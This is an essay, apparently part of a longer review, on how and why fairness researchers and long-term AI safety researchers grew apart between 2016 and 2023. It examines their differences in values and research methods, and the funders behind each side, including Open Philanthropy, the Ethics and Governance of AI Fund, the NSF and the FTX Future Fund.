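Several researchers had argued well before 2026 that the distinction between present and future dangers was a poor reason to split into two camps. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2018) called the camps "presentists" and "futurists". He proposed instead to distinguish people who develop AI because it is intellectually interesting from those who want it to benefit society, which would put presentists and futurists in the same group. Baum added that it would often be useful to emphasise near-term AI, because officials and AI researchers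 cared about it more. This was practical advice, but a fairness researcher could take it as a sign that futurists saw her subject as a way to draw attention to theirs.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) called the division a mistake in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns About AI* and urged researchers to study the connections. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone (2020) then found in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a paper for AIES, that people used "near-term" and "long-term" for four separate differences: how capable the AI systems are, how soon the effects come, how certain the effects are, and how extreme they are. These can vary independently. A simple lending model can keep families poor for generations, which is a long-term effect of a near-term system. The Medicare breach involved a very capable system and an immediate, certain and fairly small harm.

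Other researchers linked the harms of existing AI to existential risk. The position paper *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways existing AI could worsen other threats to humanity's survival. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms, such as manipulation and surveillance, weaken a society until it is destroyed by a shock it would once have survived. On this view, reducing those harms today also reduces existential risk.

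Kasirzadeh's argument gives the two groups a reason to support many of the same policies, but it doesn't change their values. If a bank's discrimination had no effect on humanity's survival, a fairness researcher would still want it to stop, but a longtermist would lose the main reason to care more about it than about other injustices. The foundation with $10 million would therefore still have to choose between the two groups' priorities.

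In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, Häggström (2026) blames the conflict mostly on misunderstandings about competition for a fixed pool of attention and resources. He thinks both fields should join forces against accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. Gebru and Torres would find this alliance hard to accept. In Truthdig's 2023 public discussion *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres described accelerationists and people who fear extinction as two schools of one movement. Torres said that both wanted much the same future and differed mainly over how likely artificial general intelligence was to kill everyone before they reached it.

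### The timing

The groups already differed in values at the start, so if values drove them apart, the difference should have grown, or begun to matter more, between 2016 and 2023. Crawford published her article before most of the joint workshops, and Baum was writing about factions in the year that both groups first shared a programme at AIES. SafeML invited fairness researchers a year later. Each group was still willing to review the other's work, whatever its members believed about future people.

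The difference may have become more visible as long-term safety researchers began discussing extinction openly at machine-learning conferences. But Torres, a former longtermist, said at the Truthdig event that people had held longtermist views before the word existed.

Gebru's own account suggests that her opinion of the values behind long-term AI safety had hardly changed in a decade, but that she could no longer avoid the people who held them. She told the same audience that more than ten years earlier, someone had explained to her that even a minute chance of extinction by AI should come before everything else, because so many people would live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous. The people who believed it were then "fringe", many AI researchers laughed at them, and she could do her work without dealing with them. By 2023 she found them at the forefront of the funding and of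 the companies building the largest models, and felt that they were preventing her from doing her job.

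## Did differences in method drive them apart?

Fairness and long-term safety researchers also came to disagree about how to study AI, but an early argument over method was among fairness researchers. In 2016, many of them were looking for mathematical definitions of fairness, such as "equal opportunity", which Hardt, Price and Srebro applied to lending. By 2019, some argued that a model could meet any of these definitions and still be part of an unfair decision.

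### The abstraction traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues presented this argument in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) at the FAT* conference in Atlanta, the same week that AIES and SafeAI met in Honolulu. They worked in the field themselves and called most of its papers excellent on their own terms. They objected to abstraction, computer science's habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. They thought fairness was a property of whole institutions, such as courts and employers, and that calling a model fair by itself was a category error.

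Their main example was a tool that American courts use before trial. It predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear at a hearing, and a judge sees the score before deciding whether to release the person, set bail or order detention. Suppose that each of two groups contains 1,000 defendants who would return to court if released, and that the tool recommends detaining 100 of them in each group. Its error rate is 10% for both, so its designers can promise equal treatment. But the judge overrules the recommendation for 50 of the 100 in the first group and only 20 of the 100 in the second. The court then wrongly detains 50 people from one group and 80 from the other. (The figures are invented.)

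Selbst and colleagues called this the framing trap, because the designers left the judge out of the system whose fairness they measured. A bank has the same problem if its loan officers can overrule its model. They described four other traps:

- **Portability:** designers reuse a tool in a setting it was not made for. The same software can sort borrowers, job applicants or defendants, but what counts as fair differs between these settings, and even between two courts.
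- **Formalism:** designers replace a disputed idea with a formula. An employer who fires someone because of their race breaks the law, while one who fires the same person for another reason may not. A definition that looks only at outcomes cannot tell the two cases apart.
- **Ripple effect:** designers overlook how a tool changes the people who use it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous. At sentencing, they may give more weight to preventing new crimes than to rehabilitation, because only the first comes with a number.
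- **Solutionism:** designers start from the technology, so they never ask whether anybody should build it.

An engineer could address the framing trap with more mathematics, by measuring how often judges follow the score and adjusting the tool accordingly. Selbst and colleagues similarly recommended including at least one social element, such as an institution, in the system under analysis. More mathematics does not address the solutionism trap. It helps only partly with the formalism trap, because a proof can show that two definitions of fairness conflict but not which one a court should prefer.

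The portability trap resembles distributional shift, which long-term safety researchers also studied. Methods for handling such shifts treat a new setting as a change in the statistics of the data. Selbst and colleagues thought this far too narrow, because two courts could have identical statistics and still disagree about what they owe a defendant.

### "Concrete Problems" and real accidents

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe made a related criticism of the safety agenda that Amodei and his co-authors had published in 2016. Their short workshop paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), compared three of the agenda's five problems with failures of systems in use. Its references suggest that they wrote it around 2020, well before the open letters.

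For safe exploration, they chose self-driving cars, whose makers collect data on public roads. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the person supervising the car was distracted by a phone. Uber's managers could review how these supervisors behaved but rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Long-term safety researchers had worked on machines that people can safely interrupt. In an earlier fatal crash in Florida, a Tesla driver could have interrupted the car's Autopilot but did not, having come to rely on it too much.

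This is the most convincing part of the criticism. A safety feature that depends on a person works only if the person uses it, and studying the algorithm will not show how bored drivers and busy managers behave.

The other two cases are weaker. For side effects, Raji and Dobbe described a lawsuit by Netflix subscribers over private records the company had exposed through a contest to improve its recommendations. They argued that companies sometimes harm people knowingly, because the company benefits and other people suffer the harm. That is true, but Amodei and his co-authors had limited themselves to unintended harm and listed privacy as a separate subject. The criticism therefore applies more to their choice of subject than to their analysis.

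Raji and Dobbe illustrated scalable oversight with a cancer-treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and published studies. In 2018, a new drug changed lung cancer treatment based on results that included only four lung cancer patients, too few to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe wrote that the programme shut down as a result, but the article they cite for the closure dates from 2017, before the drug changed treatment. They also left out reward hacking and distributional shift, the two problems for which a technical diagnosis is probably most useful.

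They concluded that researchers should identify safety problems from real cases, together with the people affected. This is good advice for cars and hospitals, but it is harder to follow when studying a system that does not exist yet, because there are no accidents to investigate.

### How long-term safety researchers work

Long-term safety researchers developed their own ways of working. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied these as an "epistemic culture", the shared practices by which a group produces knowledge. They looked at four practices: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

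Ahmed and colleagues began by describing an imaginary but typical career. A computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading forum papers on how to make them safer. Ahmed and colleagues argued that recruitment and research reinforce each other in this community, and that its moral convictions have become fused with its claims about facts. In an interview for Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed recalled meeting people who said they did not agree with all of effective altruism's ideas but liked the community.

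Prizes and forecasts can also bring in dissenting views. In March 2023, Open Philanthropy started a contest for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The contest received 135 entries. Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a 2022 tournament about existential risk. Forecasters can later be scored on questions that resolve soon, but there is no useful way to score a forecast of extinction. A FAccT reviewer might find it odd to treat a forecast as a research result.

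Posting papers online before peer review does not set these researchers apart. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewed 15 academics and described the practice as normal in AI and in the study of how people use computers. The interviewees worried that rivals would publish first and had little faith in peer review. Publishing mainly on a forum is more unusual. So is training newcomers outside universities, as the research programme MATS does. Applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

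The main argument for these habits is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and compared three months in frontier AI to three years in any other field. A researcher who expects human-level AI within two years has little reason to wait for reviewers, and forum readers can point out a mistake the same day.

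A second argument is that the most serious failures cannot be observed safely. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, explains that most AI research shows what a system can do, while alignment researchers have to show what it will not do, even under pressure. A score of 99.9% is little reassurance if the remaining 0.1% includes a disaster. Airliner designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and they have accident records and know how aircraft fail. Alignment researchers have neither for advanced AI, so they have to rely more on theory, artificial tests and attempts to make models misbehave.

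Navaie uses that argument to demand stricter standards, and it does not justify weak checking. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, he found that nine seriously discussed their limitations or remaining risks. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result. He classified the papers alone, and with only ten, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Even so, independent checks seem uncommon where they are most needed.

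Other critics thought the community was too closed. David Krueger, who had spoken at SafeML, reported several reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual conferences, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Language-processing researchers complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its answers, were rediscovering existing methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming by AI systems to ape-language experiments from fifty years ago, in which scientists hoping to find language read too much into what the apes did. The publication Transformer reported all these complaints, although its main funder also pays for much of the research it was criticising.

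The critics had trouble with peer review too. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue that included Ahmed's paper, told Hendrix that they had collected papers about power in AI that had been hard to publish. Earlier reviewers had objected that some were too negative or too general about people in the field, so the contributors reviewed one another's work. Good papers that computer scientists were unwilling to publish may have appeared as a result, but alignment researchers could defend their forum on much the same grounds.

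### From classifiers to language models

The fairness definitions of 2016 needed a decision and an outcome. To check for equal opportunity, a bank compares, for each group, whom its model approved with who repaid. A chatbot answering a question about debt makes no such decision, usually has no record of the user's group, and may answer differently the next time. Fairness researchers could still test it for stereotypes, but many, as in "Stochastic Parrots", also studied what surrounded the model, including its training text, its energy use and the company selling it.

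Long-term safety researchers, by contrast, gained real systems to experiment on. In 2016, Amodei and his co-authors had to use an imaginary cleaning robot as their example. A few years later, researchers could test their ideas about learned rewards and oversight on general-purpose models that millions of people used. Security researchers also gained a new target, since anyone could attack a chatbot by typing to it.

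This gave the groups the same systems to study, but they often asked different questions about them. Developers commonly train a chatbot by paying people to compare its answers, then rewarding it for the kind those people prefer. A long-term safety researcher may ask whether the chatbot has learned what these people want or only how to please them. Bo and colleagues note that this approach treats the human as "a training signal instead of the subject of research". A fairness researcher is more likely to ask who the people are, what they earn, and what they have to read. Raji and Dobbe had already identified poor pay for people who label disturbing material as one of the harms of producing AI.

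Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found traces of this difference in the papers they compared. Facial recognition, racial disparity and ways to involve affected people in design appeared almost only in ethics papers. Only safety papers discussed monitoring a model's written reasoning. However, both fields now study jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions), and the most striking overlap in their methods was in learning human values and preferences.

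### Technical and social work within each group

If method had divided the groups, one would expect to find engineers on one side and social scientists on the other. In fact, each group contained both kinds of work:

| | Building or proving something | Studying people and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Hashimoto and colleagues' training method for unknown minorities | Selbst and colleagues on judges and risk scores |
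| Security | Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | Apruzzese and colleagues on what real attackers do |
| Long-term safety | Learned reward functions | Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison of AI objectives with legal contracts |

Papers in the first column often have more in common with one another than with the papers beside them. Hashimoto's work on minority dialects uses the same kind of worst-case formula as Mądry's work on attackers, although Hashimoto and his co-authors also asked online workers to try their system. The security researchers' dispute about realistic threat models resembles the argument over abstraction, because Apruzzese and his co-authors complained that colleagues had proved results about a simplified world.

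The most direct evidence on what divided the fields comes from the few papers that discuss both closely. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 31% of papers that tried to connect the fields proposed some form of moral reasoning as a remedy. The share was the same among papers that attacked the other field, but only 10% among those that ignored it. Purely technical subjects were rare both in papers that tried to connect the fields and in those that attacked the other one. Researchers who worked on values and governance therefore did much of the arguing and cooperating between the fields, and engineers took little part in either.

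This suggests that differences in method better explain why the groups didn't talk to each other than why they quarrelled. A specialist in robustness and a sociologist may never read each other's papers, but that alone is no reason to denounce each other. The two sides in 2023 also didn't divide by training. Gebru had become well known for measuring error rates, and the people who signed the pause letter included a philosopher, Huw Price, and a legal scholar, Gillian Hadfield.

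Changes in method do fit the timing of the slower separation in daily work. The groups' values changed little between 2016 and 2023, but their methods changed. The share of law and social science at FAccT grew from 2018 to 2021, while alignment researchers were building up their forum. It is hard to say whether the methods or the places to publish came first. Selbst and colleagues were able to present an argument without a theorem or an experiment at a computing conference because fairness researchers had founded one that accepted such papers.

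### Attempts to combine the methods

In 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" in *Science*. The article became a common reference for "sociotechnical safety", which studies an AI system together with the people, institutions and power relations around it. This approach would have suited the Uber case, where an investigator needed to understand both the software and the managers. Dobbe continued this work in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report. He had trained as a control engineer before joining the AI Now Institute, so he had learned both kinds of method.

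It is less clear how much difference the new name has made. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not treat sociotechnical safety as a separate category in their comparison because they could not tell what it meant in practice or how it differed from other safety work. The meaning of "AI safety" is also disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining it as any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include an audit of a bank's lending model. They argue that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations tend to talk about their field.

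The two fields share some doubts about evidence. In each field, about three-quarters of the papers that engaged with the other field or combined both fields' concerns dealt with what evidence a safety claim needs. Ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers warned that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true might instead be detecting the word "not".

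Bo and colleagues asked AI safety and ethics researchers about studying people as a way to gather better evidence, surveying 93 and interviewing 17. In one part of the survey, participants rated methods for studying four risks, including human extinction and biased decisions. Some methods involved people, such as testing a remedy with users, and others did not, such as building an automatic benchmark.

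Researchers who did sociotechnical work rated the methods involving people 0.74 points higher. Technical researchers' preference was 0.32 points smaller, but they still favoured studying people when a risk was serious and already present. The preference was 0.33 points smaller for future risks than for present ones, about the same as the difference between the two groups. Some of what looks like a difference in training may therefore come from the problems people work on, since researchers cannot interview people harmed by a disaster that has not happened.

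Practical obstacles mattered more than doubts about usefulness. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated lack of time at 2.6, lack of money at 2.3, and doubts about whether such studies were useful or robust at 1.2. One interviewee had lost the funding for a $300,000 study of people using AI. Another said a computational paper cost less than $1,000. Technical researchers were also less sure how to do such studies, and worked with other disciplines less often than sociotechnical or governance researchers did.

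The survey probably understates the resistance. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, and people who dislike research on human subjects were less likely to volunteer for an interview about it. Some interviewees described pressures that a rating scale would miss. One student planned to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research, because the supervisor cared about benchmarks. A technical researcher avoided studies with people because she feared her theoretical colleagues would "think I am just here because I'm a woman".

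## Did funders hold them together or drive them apart?

Fairness and long-term safety researchers mostly relied on different funders, even while they shared workshops. Much of the money on both sides came from technology fortunes, but the donors had different goals. Long-term safety funders also gave money to security researchers, whose work they regarded as a contribution to AI safety.

| Funder | Year | Amount | Recipient | Stated purpose |
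|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy | 2015 | about $7 million | 37 research teams | keeping AI "robust and beneficial" |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | 2017–22 | $23.3 million | 39 organisations | fairness, human autonomy and justice |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon | from 2019 | up to $20 million | universities and non-profits | fairness in AI |
| Open Philanthropy | from about 2021 | $4.6 million in nine grants | academics | adversarial robustness, mostly "as a means to improve AI safety" |
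| Ford, MacArthur and other foundations | 2021 | $3.7 million | DAIR | independent research on AI's harms |
| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | $160 million by September | researchers, charities and companies | humanity's long-term prospects |
| NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | 2023–24 | $20 million planned | universities and non-profits | safety guarantees for systems that learn |

These totals can't show how much each group received. The FTX figure includes money for vaccines and other subjects unrelated to AI, and both NSF figures are for money promised rather than paid.

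### The Future of Life Institute's grants

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute invited proposals for about $6 million of the $10 million that Musk had given it, and almost 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving, thought the money would run out before the good proposals did, and added $1,186,000. It made the award in August, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*. (Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.)

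*And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced 37 winning teams, about one in eight of those that applied. Some planned to study how machines could learn what people prefer by watching them, and others planned to study AI's effects on the economy or how to keep weapons under human control. The examples the institute publicised did not include discrimination.

Dario Amodei helped Open Philanthropy review the applications a year before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared with him as first author. Open Philanthropy was especially hopeful about a few subjects, including robustness to changes of context. That subject is close to distributional shift, one of the paper's five problems.

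When the grants were announced, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the trouble with the "Terminator scenario" was "that it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI", according to the Future of Life Institute (2015). Eight years later, critics made a similar argument against the institute's pause letter, saying it distracted from problems AI was already causing.

### Security research as AI safety

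Steinhardt thanked the three sponsors of the workshop on reliable machine learning at NIPS in December 2016: the Open Philanthropy Project, as it was then called, and two Cambridge centres, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. By sponsoring it, these funders of long-term safety research helped bring security and long-term safety researchers together.

From about 2021, Open Philanthropy went further and paid academics directly for research on adversarial examples:

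| Researcher | University | Amount | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Bethge | Tübingen | $575,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
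| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Good Ventures |

Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras had written the 2017 paper on adversarial training with two colleagues. Catherine Olsson, who investigated at least five of the grants for Open Philanthropy, had been an invited speaker at SafeML in 2019. She worked on three of those grants with Daniel Dewey, a co-author of the research agenda attached to the 2015 open letter.

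Open Philanthropy described the subject of eight of the nine grants as adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". This justification did not depend on realistic attackers. A funder that worried about future systems could accept the criticism from Gilmer and his co-authors and still want to know why tiny changes make networks fail.

### The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund

In January 2017, a different set of donors started the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund with $27 million. According to Harvard Law School, they were the Knight and Hewlett foundations, the Omidyar Network, LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Jim Pallotta. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), who evaluated the fund for its donors, put the total at $26 million. Hoffman and Luminate, an offshoot of Omidyar's group, each gave $10 million of that, so more than three-quarters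 came from two technology fortunes. Hoffman had also been one of OpenAI's first backers.

The donors wanted AI that "vindicates social values of fairness, human autonomy, and justice". In July 2017, they announced their first awards, totalling $7.6 million for nine organisations (Omidyar Network, 2017). Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab received $5.9 million for work on the media, criminal justice and self-driving vehicles. The other seven shared $1.7 million. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M* lists among them Data & Society and AI Now, which was to study bias, data collection and healthcare.

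AI Now eventually received $662,000, according to Etulain and colleagues. Kate Crawford, who co-founded it, had complained in 2016 about the millions of dollars that warnings about superintelligence were attracting. The organisers of the FAT/ML workshops received $166,714, less than 1% of what the fund spent. They told the evaluators that the money helped them turn a small workshop into an independent conference. The grant may have been the fund's most effective, considering what that conference, now called FAccT, became.

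The fund also paid for some work on the other side of the divide. It gave $252,291 to the Leverhulme Centre, a co-sponsor of the 2016 workshop, to study how to make AI decisions understandable under European data-protection law. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, received $250,000 for research on experts' opinions and forecasts. The two grants made up about 2% of the fund's spending, and neither paid for technical alignment work.

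Funders linked to effective altruism also supported some fairness research. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the 2018 project in which Hashimoto and his co-authors tried to protect minorities without knowing who belonged to them. But that project used a kind of worst-case training that also interested long-term safety researchers, so a funder could support it without caring about courts, employers or the history of discrimination.

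### The foundations behind DAIR

When Timnit Gebru founded DAIR in December 2021, she wanted an institute that technology companies could not control. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) names the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation as the institute's funders. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said the field needed research "free from corporate constraints", and Ford's president, Darren Walker, spoke of inequality and bias.

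DAIR had raised $3.7 million by its launch, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021), which also lists the Rockefeller Foundation as a donor. In March 2022, Rockefeller announced nearly $200,000 for DAIR and $300,000 for Black in AI, which supports Black researchers in the field (Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022)).

Foundations with these aims still run their own programmes. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a joint fund that supports work on democracy, workers' rights, journalism and education.

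### Two government programmes

The NSF, an American government agency that pays for university research, also supported fairness and safety separately. In 2019, it started a fairness programme with Amazon, and each promised up to $10 million over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. The NSF expected to make six to nine awards that year of $750,000 to $1.25 million each, according to its *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* (2019). It wanted a lead researcher with expertise in computer science, and every project had to show "computational innovation". A sociologist who planned to interview rejected borrowers would have needed a computer scientist to lead the team. The NSF advised anyone whose proposal centred on differential privacy to try its security programme.

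In February 2023, a month before the pause letter, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a safety programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the planned $20 million. The NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), asked for strong evidence that a system would behave safely in unfamiliar conditions. It counted "competently achieving unintended objectives" as a failure, which long-term safety researchers called reward hacking. It listed criminal justice and finance as possible settings but did not include discrimination in its examples of failure. It also ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries.

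Suppose a team wanted to build a lending model that treated groups fairly, withstood dishonest brokers and did not push customers into debt to earn more fees. The fairness programme would have funded the work on equal treatment, and the safety programme might have funded the work on debt, but the work on dishonest brokers belonged in the agency's security programme. The team would have had to split the project or leave some of it out.

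The simplest explanation is that the NSF did not want two of its programmes to pay for the same research. Open Philanthropy probably did not object to security research in principle, since it was funding work on adversarial robustness itself. It also had little formal power over the awards. Its staff could observe the review process and read anonymous reviews, but the NSF chose the winners. The first awards totalled $10.9 million, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*.

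### Company money

Companies paid people in all three groups, mostly through salaries. Google employed both Gebru and Goodfellow, and many long-term safety researchers had jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Fairness researchers argued most openly about company money, probably because so much of their work was criticism of the companies' products.

Part of the argument was about conference sponsorship. ACM FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* lists packages from $5,000 to $75,000 for the conference's 2021 meeting. The most expensive included a large logo, thanks at the opening and closing sessions, eight free places and the contact details of attendees who agreed to share them. Sponsors had no say over papers, speakers or committees, and could not decide how the conference spent their money. However, one of the two people in charge of sponsorship worked at Google.

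FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship a little over a week after the company dismissed Mitchell. Michael Ekstrand, the other person in charge, told VentureBeat that keeping Google would not have been "in the best interests of the community". The conference did not reject company money altogether. DeepMind, which shared a parent company with Google, was also a sponsor, and the organisers had approached Microsoft, among other companies, since 2018.

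*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) placed this dispute in a longer series of disputes over funding. In 2018, academics withdrew from a privacy conference in Amsterdam because it was sponsored by Palantir, a data-analysis company that had a $39 million contract with the American immigration authorities. The next year, other scholars asked an American conference on privacy law to drop Palantir as a sponsor. In 2021, a group within FAccT complained that the conference did not make authors disclose who had funded their work.

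Young and colleagues' main example was an audit, published at FAccT that year, of Pymetrics' software for screening job applicants. Pymetrics helped pay for the audit, agreed on the test criteria with the researchers, and employed four of the paper's eight authors. In return, the researchers could examine source code that outsiders do not normally see. An auditor who refused such conditions might have learned less about the software, but would have been free to ask whether employers should use it.

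### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund expanded long-term safety funding for a few months. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a well-known effective altruist. When the fund opened in February 2022, its staff planned to give away at least $100 million in the first year, and perhaps $1 billion. By 1 September, they had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). That was nearly seven times what the Ethics and Governance fund spent in five years.

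Only part of this money went to AI. A $10 million award went to HelixNano, a startup working on a universal Covid vaccine. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that university research projects of all kinds received more than $13 million. At least 20 researchers at leading universities had grants of over $100,000 each.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff resigned and warned that they probably could not pay grants they had already promised. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change their career plans, and also supported some of the affected organisations.

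### Choosing topics

Funders can change what a field studies without corrupting its results. Young and colleagues recall that tobacco companies paid for research on heredity and cancer. Even when sound, these studies helped the companies by drawing attention to causes other than smoking. If funding separated the three groups in a similar way, researchers who won grants should have moved towards the funder's subject, while similar researchers who narrowly missed out should not have.

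The 2015 grants offer a way to study the effect of funding. Open Philanthropy paid for proposals that Musk's $6 million could not cover, and a study could compare those teams with the ones just below the new cut-off. Outsiders cannot make this comparison, because Open Philanthropy cannot publish the rejected proposals. It thought some of the projects would have found money elsewhere, but it was far from sure that most would.

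Open Philanthropy's account of that year suggests that ordinary grant rules can affect the choice of subject, even when nobody intends them to. Reviewers warned finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and the institute limited overheads to 15%. Open Philanthropy suspected that this had contributed to some strong applicants withdrawing, and perhaps to the shortage of projects on deep learning.

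The robustness grants are weak evidence that funders changed what people studied. Mądry had published his method about four years before the grants began, and Wagner was already testing other people's defences by 2018. Open Philanthropy probably helped both do more of the same work. The label "AI safety" may have mattered more for their younger colleagues.

The Ethics and Governance fund shows how personal connections can influence which fairness research gets funded. Etulain and colleagues report that the fund awarded 29 grants, worth $8.1 million, to people its director or its two main institutions already knew of. The fund's managers wanted to decide quickly, in what they called a "Silicon Valley mindset". When two groups have few acquaintances in common, choosing grantees this way will tend to keep their funding separate, even if nobody intends it.

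### Making careers

A grant can also give someone a job, colleagues and a name for their work. To show that this drove the groups apart, a researcher would follow people from before their first grant and check whether they later stopped writing with the other group or meeting with them.

Funders cared about researchers' careers. In 2015, Open Philanthropy did not want rejected applicants to become so discouraged that they gave up on AI safety, and it described its later grants to Schmidt, Tsipras and Xie as support for early-career research. The NSF required teams in its fairness programme to attend two meetings a year, in Washington and Seattle, and planned a yearly meeting for teams in its safety programme. Students who attended only one programme's meetings would have met mainly other people it funded.

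Etulain and colleagues found that some people funded by the Ethics and Governance fund later joined governments or companies such as Google and Facebook. Solon Barocas told them of "countless" people who had met at the fairness conference and then written a paper together for the next one. This evidence is useful but one-sided, because the donors commissioned the evaluation, only eight of 37 organisations answered its survey, and it relied largely on grantees' accounts of themselves. The evaluators also did not ask whether grantees had lost touch with long-term safety researchers.

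The collapse of FTX was close to an experiment, because it took money away from people for reasons unrelated to their research. If grants alone had kept them in long-term safety, many should have left. The result is hard to interpret because Open Philanthropy provided rescue money, and ChatGPT, released less than three weeks after the collapse, created new jobs in the field. The loss of the fund did not stop the field from growing, since the number of safety papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection more than tripled between 2023 and 2024.

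### Distrust of the other side's funders

Funding can also divide researchers who never receive any of it. Evidence for this explanation would be statements from around the time of the split in which researchers cited the other side's funding as a reason for keeping their distance.

In WIRED's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), published the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Gebru began with the FTX scandal and argued that effective altruism was "driving the research agenda" in AI. She accused the movement of creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Four months later, Mitchell said the pause letter's priorities suited the Future of Life Institute's supporters, who had included Musk.

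This explanation fits the events of 2022 and 2023 better than the other two. Separate funding already existed before SafeML, in Musk's gift and the Ethics and Governance fund. But by 2022 the FTX fund was discussing giving away as much as $1 billion in a year, almost forty times what the Ethics and Governance fund had raised. Its founder's company then collapsed publicly, which gave people who had ignored long-term safety funding a reason to ask about it.

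Gebru distrusted her own side's funders as well as her opponents'. In 2021, she wrote in *The Guardian* that the technology leaders who pushed people like her out also "control big philanthropy", and DAIR planned to earn part of its income from consulting so that it would depend less on donors. Other critics distrusted Amazon's role in the NSF programme, although AIwire (2019) reported that the company had no part in choosing the winners. Researchers who distrusted their own side's money were unlikely to trust Musk's or Bankman-Fried's.

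None of this proves that the funders did what their critics suspected. A donation may not change an institute's opinions, and donors often choose people who already agree with them. But suspicion can keep people away even when it is mistaken. In 2016, Steinhardt ended his invitation to the NIPS workshop by thanking Open Philanthropy. By 2023, the same acknowledgment would probably have discouraged some fairness researchers from attending.

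## What was lost and what was gained?

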